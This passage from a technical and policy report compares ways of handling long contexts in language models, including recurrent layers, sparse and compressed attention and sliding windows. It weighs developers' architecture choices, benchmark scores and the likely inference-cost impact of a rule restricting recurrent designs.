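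Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which Kimi K3 uses, saves more memory by storing a single compressed entry per token. *KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal to keep caches as an assistant's long-term memory, gives DeepSeek-V3's total cache size as 70,272 bytes per token, or 576 two-byte numbers in each of 61 layers. Without compression or sharing, 128 heads of the usual size would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times as many. MLA requires more arithmetic during decoding because it compares each query with an entry of 576 numbers instead of a key of 128.

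In a sliding-window attention layer, storage and the arithmetic and reading needed for each new token all stop growing once the text is longer than the window, which often holds only 128 tokens. Some older information still reaches the layer through the layers below, which have their own windows.

Sparse attention, as in K3.1 Pro, reduces arithmetic and reading but not storage. The layer scores every earlier token with a test that takes little compute, then uses the scores to choose which tokens to read.

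| Method | Attention arithmetic | Memory stored | Memory read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Unchanged | Smaller, still grows | Smaller, still grows |
| MLA | Higher in decode | Much smaller, still grows | Much smaller, still grows |
| Sliding window | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Sparse attention | Much lower, still grows | Slightly larger | Much smaller, still grows |
| Compressed sparse attention | Much lower, still grows | Much smaller, still grows | Much smaller, still grows |
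| Recurrent layer | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Developers can also store each number in the cache with fewer bits. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) cuts Kimi K3's cache from 27,648 bytes per token to 9,072 this way. But this works with or without recurrence, so it has little bearing on whether to use recurrence.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention

MiniMax has published one of the most thorough tests of sparse attention. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, added a small index branch to ordinary GQA. For each new token, a layer goes through these steps:

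1. The index branch computes one short query for each of the layer's four groups of heads and compares it with a short index key for every earlier token.
2. It divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its best-matching token.
3. Each group selects 16 blocks. The block containing the current token always takes one of the places.
4. The main branch runs exact softmax attention on the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them.

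Selecting the top 16 is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training signal can't adjust the index branch's scores. The researchers therefore trained the index branch to match how the main branch distributed its attention over the selected tokens. They also ran full attention for the first 40 billion tokens of training, so that the index branch could learn before its selections affected the model.

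They then compared three versions of a model, training each on 3 trillion tokens. The model has 109 billion weights and uses 6 billion of them for any one token. One version used GQA throughout, and another used sparse attention for everything after the warm-up. The third used GQA for 2.6 trillion tokens and then switched to sparse attention. They later trained the third version on another 140 billion tokens of long texts for the tests at 128,000 tokens.

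| Test | GQA | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| HELMET (varied long-text tasks), 128,000 tokens | 46.5 | – | 45.9 |

The model trained with sparse attention from the start did about as well as the GQA model, and the converted one was slightly weaker at mathematics and programming. This trial used a larger model and more data than Moonshot's comparison of Kimi Linear with MLA, so the evidence that sparse attention preserves quality is at least as good as the evidence that recurrence does. However, the converted model scored 2.1 points lower on the part of HELMET that involves finding and ranking passages, and Lai and colleagues list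 long-text retrieval as unfinished work.

At a million tokens, the sparse design does 28.4 times less attention arithmetic per token. The paper's formulas show where the remaining work goes. Averaged over a prompt of *N* tokens, the operations per token in each layer are:

GQA: 2 × 64 × 128 × *N*

Sparse: 4 × 128 × *N* + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048

The first sparse term is the index branch's scan of the text, and the second is exact attention on the selected tokens. An index key of 128 numbers reproduces the published figure. At a million tokens, the scan accounts for almost nine-tenths of the remaining work. Because the scan grows with the text, the saving can never exceed a factor of 32. By the same formulas, the saving is about a factor of 16 at 128,000 tokens and disappears at around 4,000 tokens.

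On Nvidia's H800 chip, prefill ran 14.2 times faster at a million tokens and decoding 7.6 times faster. The prefill speedup was only half that expected from the reduction in arithmetic, because selecting blocks and gathering the queries for each one takes time. The software limits this overhead by loading each block once for all the queries that selected it, which allows about 85 operations per byte read instead of 16.

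The decoding speedup matches the ratio of bytes read. If index keys use two bytes per number, each token has a 256-byte index key and 2,048 bytes of ordinary keys and values. At a million tokens, a sparse layer reads all the index keys and the selected blocks, about 273 MB, while a GQA layer reads 2.1 GB, or 7.9 times as much. Such a close match suggests that the test timed only the attention operations, so a whole model would speed up less because it also has to read its weights.

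The layer still stores every key and value, and it adds index keys that would make its cache about an eighth larger. According to vLLM's guide to MiniMax M3, the model uses ordinary cache storage alongside a separate index cache. For the 109-billion-weight model, the cache for one user at a million tokens would take about 99 GB, compared with 88 GB for plain GQA.

MiniMax advertises different figures for M3, the product that uses this method. It says that at a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the computation per token that its previous generation needed, and is more than 9 times faster in prefill and 15 times faster in decoding. NVIDIA's *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3* identifies the older model as M2. The two products differ in more than attention, so these gains can't be attributed to sparse attention alone. Only the factors of 28.4, 14.2 and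 7.6 come from comparing attention methods with the same arrangement of heads. Neither set of figures includes a comparison between M3 and a recurrent hybrid.

### DeepSeek's compressed attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced storage as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer that mostly alternate through the model.

In a layer with compressed sparse attention, a learned weighted average combines the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. Each entry also draws on the previous four tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. An indexer then scores the entries, and the layer attends to those with the highest scores (1,024 of them in the larger model, V4-Pro). Layers with heavily compressed attention combine every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves only 8,192 entries at a million tokens, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them. Both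 kinds of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because a token can't use the entry for its own unfinished group.

With a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache of V3.2, which already used sparse attention. DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2 per cent of what a common form of grouped-query attention (GQA) would need. For a model with 61 layers, that is roughly 5,000 bytes per token.

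*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces this to 890 bytes, mainly by sharing entries between layers. Only four of the model's 40 layers create long-range entries. Two others use only a sliding window, and the remaining 34 reuse entries from an earlier layer. Three of the four layers that create entries store one for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. At about four bits per number, each entry takes 288 bytes and its index key takes 68, so the total per token is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

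| Model | Layers that remember earlier text | Cache per token | Cache at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 MLA | 70,272 bytes | 74 GB |
| Kimi K3, 16 bits per number | 24 MLA, 69 recurrent | 27,648 bytes | 29 GB |
| Kimi K3, about 4 bits per number | 24 MLA, 69 recurrent | 9,072 bytes | 9.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 compressed | About 5,000 bytes | About 5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 compressed or shared, 2 sliding-window | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

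K3's recurrent state adds about 0.4 GB to its totals. V4.1-Flash has no recurrent layers, and even at similar precision it stores about a tenth as much as K3. It is a smaller model, with 552 billion weights (not counting a large lookup table) compared with K3's 2.8 trillion, and Moonshot could adopt some of the same methods. But a developer doesn't need recurrence to get a very small cache.

Given the same sizes, V4.1-Flash would also read only about 0.2 GB of index keys and entries to produce each token at a context of a million tokens, compared with about 8 GB for the weights in use at half a byte each. With a single user, replacing some of its attention with recurrence could therefore speed up decoding very little. DeepSeek also reports that the arithmetic per token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

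The main uncertainty is how these methods affect quality. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash reasons about as well as K3 but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. These models differ in size, data and training, so their scores don't isolate compression's effect on accuracy. MiniMax ran a much better controlled comparison, but it tested a method that leaves the cache at full size.

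DeepSeek's sliding windows create a snapshot problem similar to that of recurrent hybrids. To resume from a saved text, the model needs the contents of each layer's window at that point. In V4, these took up nearly half of the long-term cache. V4.1-Flash keeps them for only a few minutes and, if they are missing, reprocesses the last 128 tokens. An exact reconstruction would require reprocessing 2,560 tokens for the first 20 layers, because each layer's window depends on the window below. DeepSeek found that the 128-token approximation barely affected the answers.

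### Kwai Summary Attention

The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes another way to compress the text. The model inserts a summary token after every eight text tokens. In three of every four layers, tokens attend to nearby text in full and to distant text only through the summaries. Version 2 then pools every 128 distant summaries into one entry that represents 1,024 tokens. The remaining layers keep the original text but use the summaries to select the few blocks to attend to.

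In a model with 1.9 billion weights, the cache at 128,000 tokens was 73.7 per cent smaller than with full attention, and prefill was 2.16 times as fast. A recurrent hybrid with the same layout could shrink the cache by at most 75 per cent. Compared with version 1, the cache was 40.4 per cent smaller and decoding was 1.27 times as fast. The model was still better at retrieval than its full-attention counterpart, but it got worse at tasks that need the whole text, such as finding the most frequent words.

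The pooled entries still accumulate, though very slowly. If heads don't share keys and values, then at about 65,000 tokens the entries in one layer contain as many numbers as a Gated DeltaNet state, and at a million tokens they contain 16 times as many. Even then, the layers that keep the original text use far more memory, so a fixed-size state would save little more.

### Recurrent layers against sliding windows

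A developer who had to remove recurrent layers could replace them with sliding-window attention. Two research groups have directly compared the two methods in small models that also have full-attention layers.

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six hybrids and an all-attention model. Each hybrid alternated full-attention layers with layers of another type. In three hybrids, those other layers used attention windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the rest, they used Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 or Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention that fades its state at a fixed rate. The researchers trained four sizes of each design on texts of 16,000 tokens, using up to 1,000 training tokens per weight. The largest models had 217 million weights, including those that turn tokens into numbers.

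All seven designs predicted ordinary text about equally well. Early in training, they differed a lot on a measure of how well they used distant text, and the 2,048-token window scored worst. These differences nearly disappeared with more training. The researchers used fitted curves to predict results for a model of 665 million weights. They trained only the full-attention model and the 128-token hybrid at that size, so the forecast for recurrent hybrids is untested.

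They then limited parts of the finished models to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made the models much worse at using distant text, while limiting the recurrent or window layers made little difference. Even Gated DeltaNet, which could carry information from the whole text, seems to have carried little that helped with prediction. Afendulev and colleagues found an early instruction about which language to use in the recurrent state, and this test might not detect such information. But for looking up facts, recurrent layers seem to have no large advantage over a short window.

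Large windows probably lagged because a 2,048-token window already contains most of what helps to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little practice at searching further back. With a 128-token window, they have to learn to do so. Removing position encoding from the full-attention layers also helped. In the 665-million-weight model with 128-token windows, it raised the RULER score at 16,000 tokens from 46.1 to 52.9, compared with 47.2 for full attention. That comparison did not include recurrent hybrids.

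Liu, He and Qiu (2026) got results more favourable to recurrence in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*. They compared 128-token windows with Gated DeltaNet and GLA, an older kind of gated linear attention, in models of 376 million, 776 million and 1 billion weights. Each model had three window or recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, and the main versions had no position encoding in the full-attention layers. They trained each model on 50 billion tokens in texts of 4,000 tokens, then on 5 billion more in texts of 32,000.

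After the first stage, the window hybrids did better on texts longer than any they had trained on, while the recurrent hybrids did better within the training length. After the second stage, the recurrent hybrids were also better on long texts. Liu and colleagues attribute the window hybrids' weaker results on long texts to habits they learned from short texts and kept. Widening the windows during the second stage reduced the problem. This is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' results, because their models were trained on long texts from the start and had no short-text habits to overcome.

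Most developers train on short texts first, so the second trial is closer to normal practice. But 5 billion tokens is a very short second stage, and a developer could also train on longer texts from the start, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash, using texts of 64,000 tokens. The recurrent models' advantage may therefore come partly from the training schedule.

Recurrence also did better in the comparison between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, where Olmo Hybrid scored 6 points higher on RULER at 64,000 tokens with the same method for long texts. This is the largest of these trials, with models of 7 billion weights. However, Olmo 3's windows hold 4,096 tokens, which is even more than in the slowest-learning model in Qiao's experiments. A version with 128-token windows might have come closer to Olmo Hybrid's score, although Olmo 3 was trained on so much more text that its large windows may no longer have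 held it back.

Recurrence also has no obvious speed advantage here. The next table compares one head of size 128 in each design, with 2 bytes per number in the window and 4 in the recurrent state.

| Per head | 128-token window | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stored | 66 KB | 66 KB |
| Memory moved per new token | 66 KB | 131 KB |
| Prefill operations per token | 66,000 | 213,000 |

The recurrent head moves twice as much data because it has to write its state back. If eight query heads shared each set of keys and values, the window would need only about 8 KB per query head. Olmo 3's 4,096-token windows are 32 times as large, so they save much less. These figures exclude software delays, but they suggest that short windows would cost no more to run than the recurrent layers they replaced.

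### Could a window or a summary count as a recurrent state?

These substitutes would be useless to a developer if the restriction covered them too, and DeepSeek's own description could be read as bringing its model under the restriction. To manage memory, *DeepSeek-V4* treats the sliding window and any tokens still waiting for compression "as a state-space model". Both take up a fixed amount of space, and their contents change as the text goes on.

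But this describes how the software allocates memory, not how the layer computes. A window layer keeps its tokens separate and never uses its own old entries to write a new one. Information can move up from one window layer to the next, but the number of layers limits how far along the text it travels, whereas a recurrent layer can pass it along indefinitely.

Compressed summaries are closer to recurrence because they blend tokens. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that the compressed history changes as the model writes, and its entries are valid only for the text that produced them. A rule against any memory that blends tokens would prohibit DeepSeek's and Kuaishou's designs, but a rule against only fixed-size blended memories would allow them, because their memory grows with the text.

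A clearer test would be whether a layer uses an old summary to produce its next one. In DeepSeek's design, each entry comes from a small group of tokens and stays the same once the group is complete. Kuaishou's pooled entries are also final, and the model doesn't pass them on to later layers. Suppose instead that a developer limited the memory to 1,000 summaries and merged the oldest two whenever it was full. The oldest summary would then be a recurrent state, even if the developer called it compression, because each merge would blend the next-oldest summary into its previous value.

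### What recurrence still adds

The benefit of recurrence depends on the substitute. Recurrence uses much less memory than MiniMax's method. With recurrent layers in three-quarters of the model, the 99 GB cache calculated for the 109-billion-weight model would shrink to about 25 GB. A machine could hold caches for nearly four times as many users, and a provider that runs prefill and decode on separate machines would send about a quarter as much data between them. DeepSeek similarly reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that storing and moving caches became a more prominent bottleneck once sparse attention had reduced the arithmetic.

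Long-term storage widens the gap further. *KV-LTM* considers an assistant that saves everything it reads, at 30,000 tokens a day. DeepSeek-V3's all-MLA cache would add 0.77 TB per user each year. Kimi Linear, at 8,064 bytes per token, would add about 0.09 TB, plus a recurrent state for each session. V4.1-Flash, at 890 bytes per token, would add about 0.01 TB, so a compressed cache can save even more storage than recurrence.

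Sliding windows remove recurrence's memory advantage without compression. If Moonshot replaced K3's 69 recurrent layers with 128-token windows using MLA entries, the windows would take about 10 MB, compared with roughly 430 MB for the recurrent state. Snapshots would shrink by the same factor, and the software could discard rejected draft tokens without rebuilding a state. The 24 attention layers would need 29 GB at a million tokens in either version.

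Moonshot might lose some accuracy on long texts and the option of adopting recurrent layers that are better at tracking changes. The trials gave conflicting results on the loss of accuracy. They cover models of up to 7 billion weights and texts of up to 64,000 tokens, but the largest savings from recurrence come on texts many times longer.

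## What model developers have chosen

Large developers can run private experiments at larger scales than published trials, and they pay for the chips that serve the finished model. Their decisions about adopting recurrence are therefore some evidence of its value. By late 2026 they still disagreed about whether to use it, and MiniMax had switched approaches twice.

### MiniMax

In January 2025, MiniMax released a model with 456 billion weights and 80 layers, 70 of them recurrent. *MiniMax-01* (2025), its technical report, says the company chose that size so the model could process more than a million tokens on one machine with 640 GB of memory, using one byte per weight. The weights leave 184 GB free. By the usual formula, grouped-query attention in all 80 layers would need 328 GB of cache for a million tokens at two bytes per number, while the 10 attention layers that MiniMax kept need 41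 GB. An all-attention version could have fitted only with a less precise cache, which at one byte per number would have left 20 GB free.

Nine months later, MiniMax gave up recurrence. MiniMax-M2 has 230 billion weights and full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* On the standard tests of 2024, MiniMax's hybrids had looked as good as full attention. At a larger scale, they showed clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, which requires linking several facts. The team designed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether those tests would predict the performance of a still larger model, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, which the hybrid was meant to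 save.

MiniMax gave up a lot by going back to full attention with M2. If the heads in both models are the same size, M2's cache takes about six times as much memory per token as the older model's, even though M2 has half as many weights. The longest text MiniMax's model could handle also fell from millions of tokens to 192,000.

The evidence behind the decision is hard to judge from outside. The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats the finding about multi-hop reasoning but gives no scores for it, and its tables compare full attention only with sliding windows. The weakness might also come from Lightning Attention's fixed decay rate or from having so few attention layers. But Ling 2.5, with about a trillion weights, uses the same kind of recurrent layer in the same seven-to-one ratio, so another developer evidently found the design good enough at twice the size.

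Sun expected linear and sparse attention to become more useful as texts grew longer and chip improvements slowed. Many readers nevertheless took Sun's post as proof that more efficient forms of attention don't work. The researcher tscholak (2025), whose own team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said that.

That happened within a year. MiniMax wanted M3, released in June 2026, to handle more complex agent tasks, and the company names longer contexts as one of the main difficulties. In one demonstration, M3 spent about 24 hours speeding up a program for Nvidia chips and called its tools 1,959 times. Work like this produces a very long record that the model may need to consult.

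MiniMax used sparse attention in M3 and did not return to recurrence. Lai and colleagues say they kept the softmax to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. They don't report testing a recurrent hybrid against their design. M3 is therefore good evidence that a developer can reach a million tokens without recurrence, but weak evidence that recurrence would have been worse.

### Developers that scaled recurrence up

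Moonshot went in the opposite direction from K2, which had MLA in every layer. The company tested Kimi Delta Attention in the 48-billion-weight Kimi Linear, then used it in K3, which is 58 times as large. Raschka calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3.1 Pro, released in October after Moonshot had served K3 to customers for three months, kept all 69 recurrent layers, so the company had apparently found no reason to return to K2's design.

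Alibaba moved more gradually. It introduced its hybrid in Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion weights, and then used the same three-to-one layout in the main Qwen3.5 series in February 2026. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion weights, and 45 of its 60 layers are recurrent. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept the design through Qwen3.8 and that a preview of Qwen4 also uses Gated DeltaNet.

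Alibaba has also published a controlled comparison. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes three models that each have 25 billion weights and use 3 billion of them for any one token. One model uses full attention in every layer. The other two use it in a quarter of their layers. In the remaining layers, one uses Gated DeltaNet and the other uses 128-token sliding windows. Alibaba trained each model on 400 billion tokens of short texts and 80 billion tokens of texts up to 32,000 tokens long.

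The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 per cent on nine tests, compared with 51.2 for the window hybrid and 49.9 for full attention. It beat full attention on eight tests and the window hybrid on seven. The largest gap between the two hybrids was on the MATH test, where the recurrent hybrid scored 54.0 and the window hybrid 45.5. This trial is larger than most that compared recurrence with short windows, and its results favour recurrence more clearly. But the nine tests mainly cover knowledge, mathematics and programming, and none measures recall from a long text. The window hybrid also beat full attention on seven tests, so either hybrid would have looked like an improvement on it.

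The same paper also tested leaving position encoding out of the attention layers, which had improved long-text scores in Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid. Alibaba found little difference during pretraining, but after later training its models without position encoding were much more likely to never stop writing. It therefore kept the encoding, while Moonshot left it out of K3. A retrieval test with short answers would probably miss this failure to stop.

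Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models rely on recurrence even more heavily. By Sebastian Raschka's count, the Nano version has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, and the Super version has 40 and 8. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so its choice is weaker evidence than Moonshot's or Alibaba's about the cost of serving a model.

Yandex had no stake in Kimi Delta Attention, so its decision is more informative about that layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that in Yandex's own trials, on models of 5 to 15 billion weights, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points and MMLU-Pro by 5. Moonshot, which invented the layer, had measured a gain of 3.1 points on MMLU-Pro, so its preference for its own layer seems justified. But both companies were comparing one recurrent layer with another, and a developer under a restriction would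 lose both layers.

### Leading open models without recurrence

DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 all reach long contexts through sparse or compressed attention. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, relies on sliding windows instead. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that models that mix sliding-window and full attention match or beat full attention alone if each head has a learned setting that lets it pay little or no attention to any token. Without this setting, a head has to spread all its attention over the tokens in its window, even when none of them is useful. Xiaomi still uses sliding windows in MiMo-V2.6 Pro.

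MiniMax had much less success with windows. It converted versions of M2 to a mixture of windows and full attention, then trained them further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. On a test of finding common words, the window version matched full attention at 32,000 tokens, but scored 72 to full attention's 90 at 128,000. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, it scored 50.2 to full attention's 54.7, although it did better on some shorter agent tasks.

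The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Sun explains that the attention heads that search the whole text form early in training, and that later training can hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the start can develop those heads in the layers that keep full attention, while a model converted to windows after training may lose some of the heads it depends on. Windows are therefore probably a better fallback for a developer's next model than for one it has already trained.

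### Recurrent and sparse layers together

Some recent models use sparse attention in their attention layers and recurrence in the rest. They are the most relevant evidence about the effects of a restriction, because their developers had sparse attention, the main substitute for recurrence, and still chose to use both.

The clearest case is Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. GLM-5.2 used sparse attention and no recurrence. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 34 recurrent layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 11 layers that combine MLA with sparse attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Z.ai's guide, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, compares the model with GLM-5.3, which is larger and has no recurrence. On average, each layer of GLM-5.3-Flash needs a cache 4.4 times smaller and a third of the computation for attention.

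Most of the memory saving comes from recurrence. Only 11 of the 45 layers keep a cache, which alone reduces cache memory by a factor of 4.1. The rest probably comes from a method that merges every four index keys into one. Sparse attention had left Z.ai's storage requirements almost unchanged, and recurrence reduced them. The company says it is now applying the same design to larger models.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48 layers, with the familiar ratio of three recurrent layers to each sparse-attention layer, according to SemiAnalysis. Alibaba pretrained the model with full attention in a quarter of the layers, then switched those to sparse attention during later training on texts of 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the sparse attention operation runs 7.6 times faster than full attention in prefill and 4.9 times faster in decoding.

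The new model also scored higher than Alibaba's 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on 8 of 14 tests, with about a ninth of the training computation. Adopting recurrence can't explain that gain, because three-quarters of the layers in both models are recurrent. Alibaba changed the training method, the connections between layers and the way the model stores common word sequences, among other things.

### Capability scores

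Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several tests of each model into an Intelligence Index. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the scores from the summer of 2026. K3 came fourth of 580 models with 57.1, and the next open-weight model of any architecture was GLM-5.2 with 51.1. The score for GLM-5.3-Flash comes from a slightly later version of the index, and a dash marks models released after the ranking.

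| Model | Date | Recurrent share of sequence layers | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 88% | 51.1 or less |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | None | 51.1 or less |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 75% | 51.1 or less |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Early 2026 | 83% | 51.1 or less |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | None | 51.1 or less |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | None | 51.1 or less |
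| GLM-5.2 | By July 2026 | None | 51.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 74% | 57.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 76% | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 75% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 74% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | Not published | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Not published | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | By July 2026 | Not published | 59.9 |

Three-quarters of the layers in K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash are recurrent, and both models scored close to the best closed models of the same summer. This weakens the worry that MiniMax raised in 2025, at least for hybrids that use attention in a quarter of their layers. A high average score could still hide a weakness in multi-hop reasoning, as the older tests did for MiniMax.

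The table can't show that recurrence made these models better. K3 has nearly four times as many weights as GLM-5.2 and uses 2.6 times as many per token. GLM-5.3-Flash has a ninth of K3's weights and roughly the same recurrent share, yet it scores about the same, so data and training methods can evidently matter as much as size. Even comparing Z.ai's two models doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence, because Z.ai trained the newer one on a new collection of 30 trillion tokens and changed several other parts of the design.

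Some evidence suggests that recurrence is not a decisive advantage. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, measures how long each leading open model took to match the score of an earlier closed one. Before K3, the shortest delay was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has no recurrent layers. Alibaba's and Nvidia's hybrids were also not well ahead of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 in the first half of 2026, as they should have been if recurrence gave them a decisive advantage.

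The changes companies made to their own designs are probably better evidence than the scores. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all had working models without recurrence, and each switched to a design that was about three-quarters recurrent. Only MiniMax moved away from recurrence. Changing architecture is risky and expensive, so the three that adopted it must have expected a worthwhile gain. But they could read one another's papers and code, so their decisions were not independent. It is also hard to tell how much they gained, because the companies that did not use recurrence remained competitive.

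### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The most capable models provide almost no evidence of which architectures developers choose, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap on its index is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

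The companies' smaller open-weight models only hint at the designs of the products they sell, which may be quite different. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3 combine full attention with sliding windows and have no recurrent layers, but Google also released RecurrentGemma, a small recurrent hybrid, in 2024. OpenAI's Astra is reportedly looped, meaning that it repeats layers, but this doesn't show whether it carries a recurrent state along the text.

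A regulator would have to ask the three companies which architectures they use before it could estimate the effect of a restriction. If they already use full or sparse attention, a rule with the middle scope would leave the leading products untouched and mostly affect Chinese developers and Nvidia. If they use recurrent hybrids, the rule would affect most of the market.

### Investments in software and chips

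Developers also choose designs that suit their existing software and chips, which in 2025 favoured attention. MiniMax had to redesign its training and serving software completely for MiniMax-01. Sun listed three problems that engineers still had to solve before linear attention could deliver its savings: the state's sensitivity to rounding, prefix caching and speculative decoding. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2 partly because of the tools available at the time, and those tools have since improved.

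Some of that improvement came from Moonshot, which says in its K3 announcement that it contributed code for reusing shared openings to vLLM, and that more than 90 per cent of the input in its coding traffic now comes from the cache. Alibaba wrote new software for Gated DeltaNet that runs two to three times faster than a common open-source version in the forward pass, and about twice as fast in the backward pass used for training. Other companies can build on such work, so the next developer to adopt recurrence has less engineering to do than MiniMax did.

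AI is also making it easier to switch architectures. Moonshot says ​​late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising low-level chip programs. Z.ai used an agent based on GLM-5.3 to help adapt its serving software to GLM-5.3-Flash, and the finished system ran three times as fast as the first version on the same hardware. The same tools could help developers move back to attention if they had to.

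A developer's chips can make recurrence more valuable. Z.ai serves GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips limited mainly by memory capacity and bandwidth, and the smaller cache that recurrence allows eases both limits. A company with plenty of Nvidia's newest chips has less reason to do the extra engineering. Z.ai's decision may therefore reflect a memory shortage that its American competitors don't share. Moonshot's decision to keep recurrence in K3.1 Pro may partly reflect software it had already invested in.

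## What a restriction would cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a rule against recurrence would cost. Hoel comes closest, accepting that designs meant to avoid consciousness may need more computing power, but he calls this speculation for now and gives no figure. Published measurements of speed, memory and usage still allow a rough estimate, although several inputs have to be guesses.

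### A formula for running costs

A restriction raises a provider's inference costs only for the models it covers, and only on texts where the replacement is more expensive to run:

rise in inference cost = *r* × Σ *w* × (*c* − 1)

Here *r* is the share of inference spending that goes to recurrent models. For each type of workload, *w* is its share of those models' cost, and *c* is the cost of the fallback (the non-recurrent design a developer would use instead) divided by the cost of the recurrent model. Σ sums over all workload types.

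Take a provider that runs recurrent hybrids for everything, so that *r* is 1. All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Length of text | Share of cost | Cost ratio, good sparse attention | Adds | Cost ratio, full attention | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Medium | 35% | 1.15 | 5.25% | 1.6 | 21% |
| Very long | 15% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 4.0 | 45% |
| **Total** | | | **about 13%** | | **66%** |

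The cost ratio for very long texts affects the estimate most. Raising that ratio alone from 1.5 to 4 takes the total cost increase from 13 to 50 per cent, while raising only the medium ratio from 1.15 to 1.6 takes it to 29 per cent. The workload shares matter more when the fallback is more expensive. Moving ten points of cost from short texts to very long ones adds 5 points to the total increase with sparse attention and 30 with full attention.

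### How long real texts are

Until recently, most requests were short. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to just over 6,000 by November 2025, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000. Kimi K3's recurrent layers begin to save memory compared with MLA at roughly 6,000 tokens.

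Agents have since come to account for much more usage, though their share varies widely between groups of users. *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers OpenRouter classifies as agents produced 76 per cent of its tokens in October 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. In a study comparing ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, Codex produced 63 per cent of the output tokens at outside organisations but only 16.5 per cent for individuals, according to *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026).

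*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how much text agents process. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. Each step an agent takes is one call to the model. At the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Of the 357,161 steps, 11 per cent had less than 32,000 tokens in the cache, 44 per cent had between 32,000 and 128,000, and 45 per cent had more.

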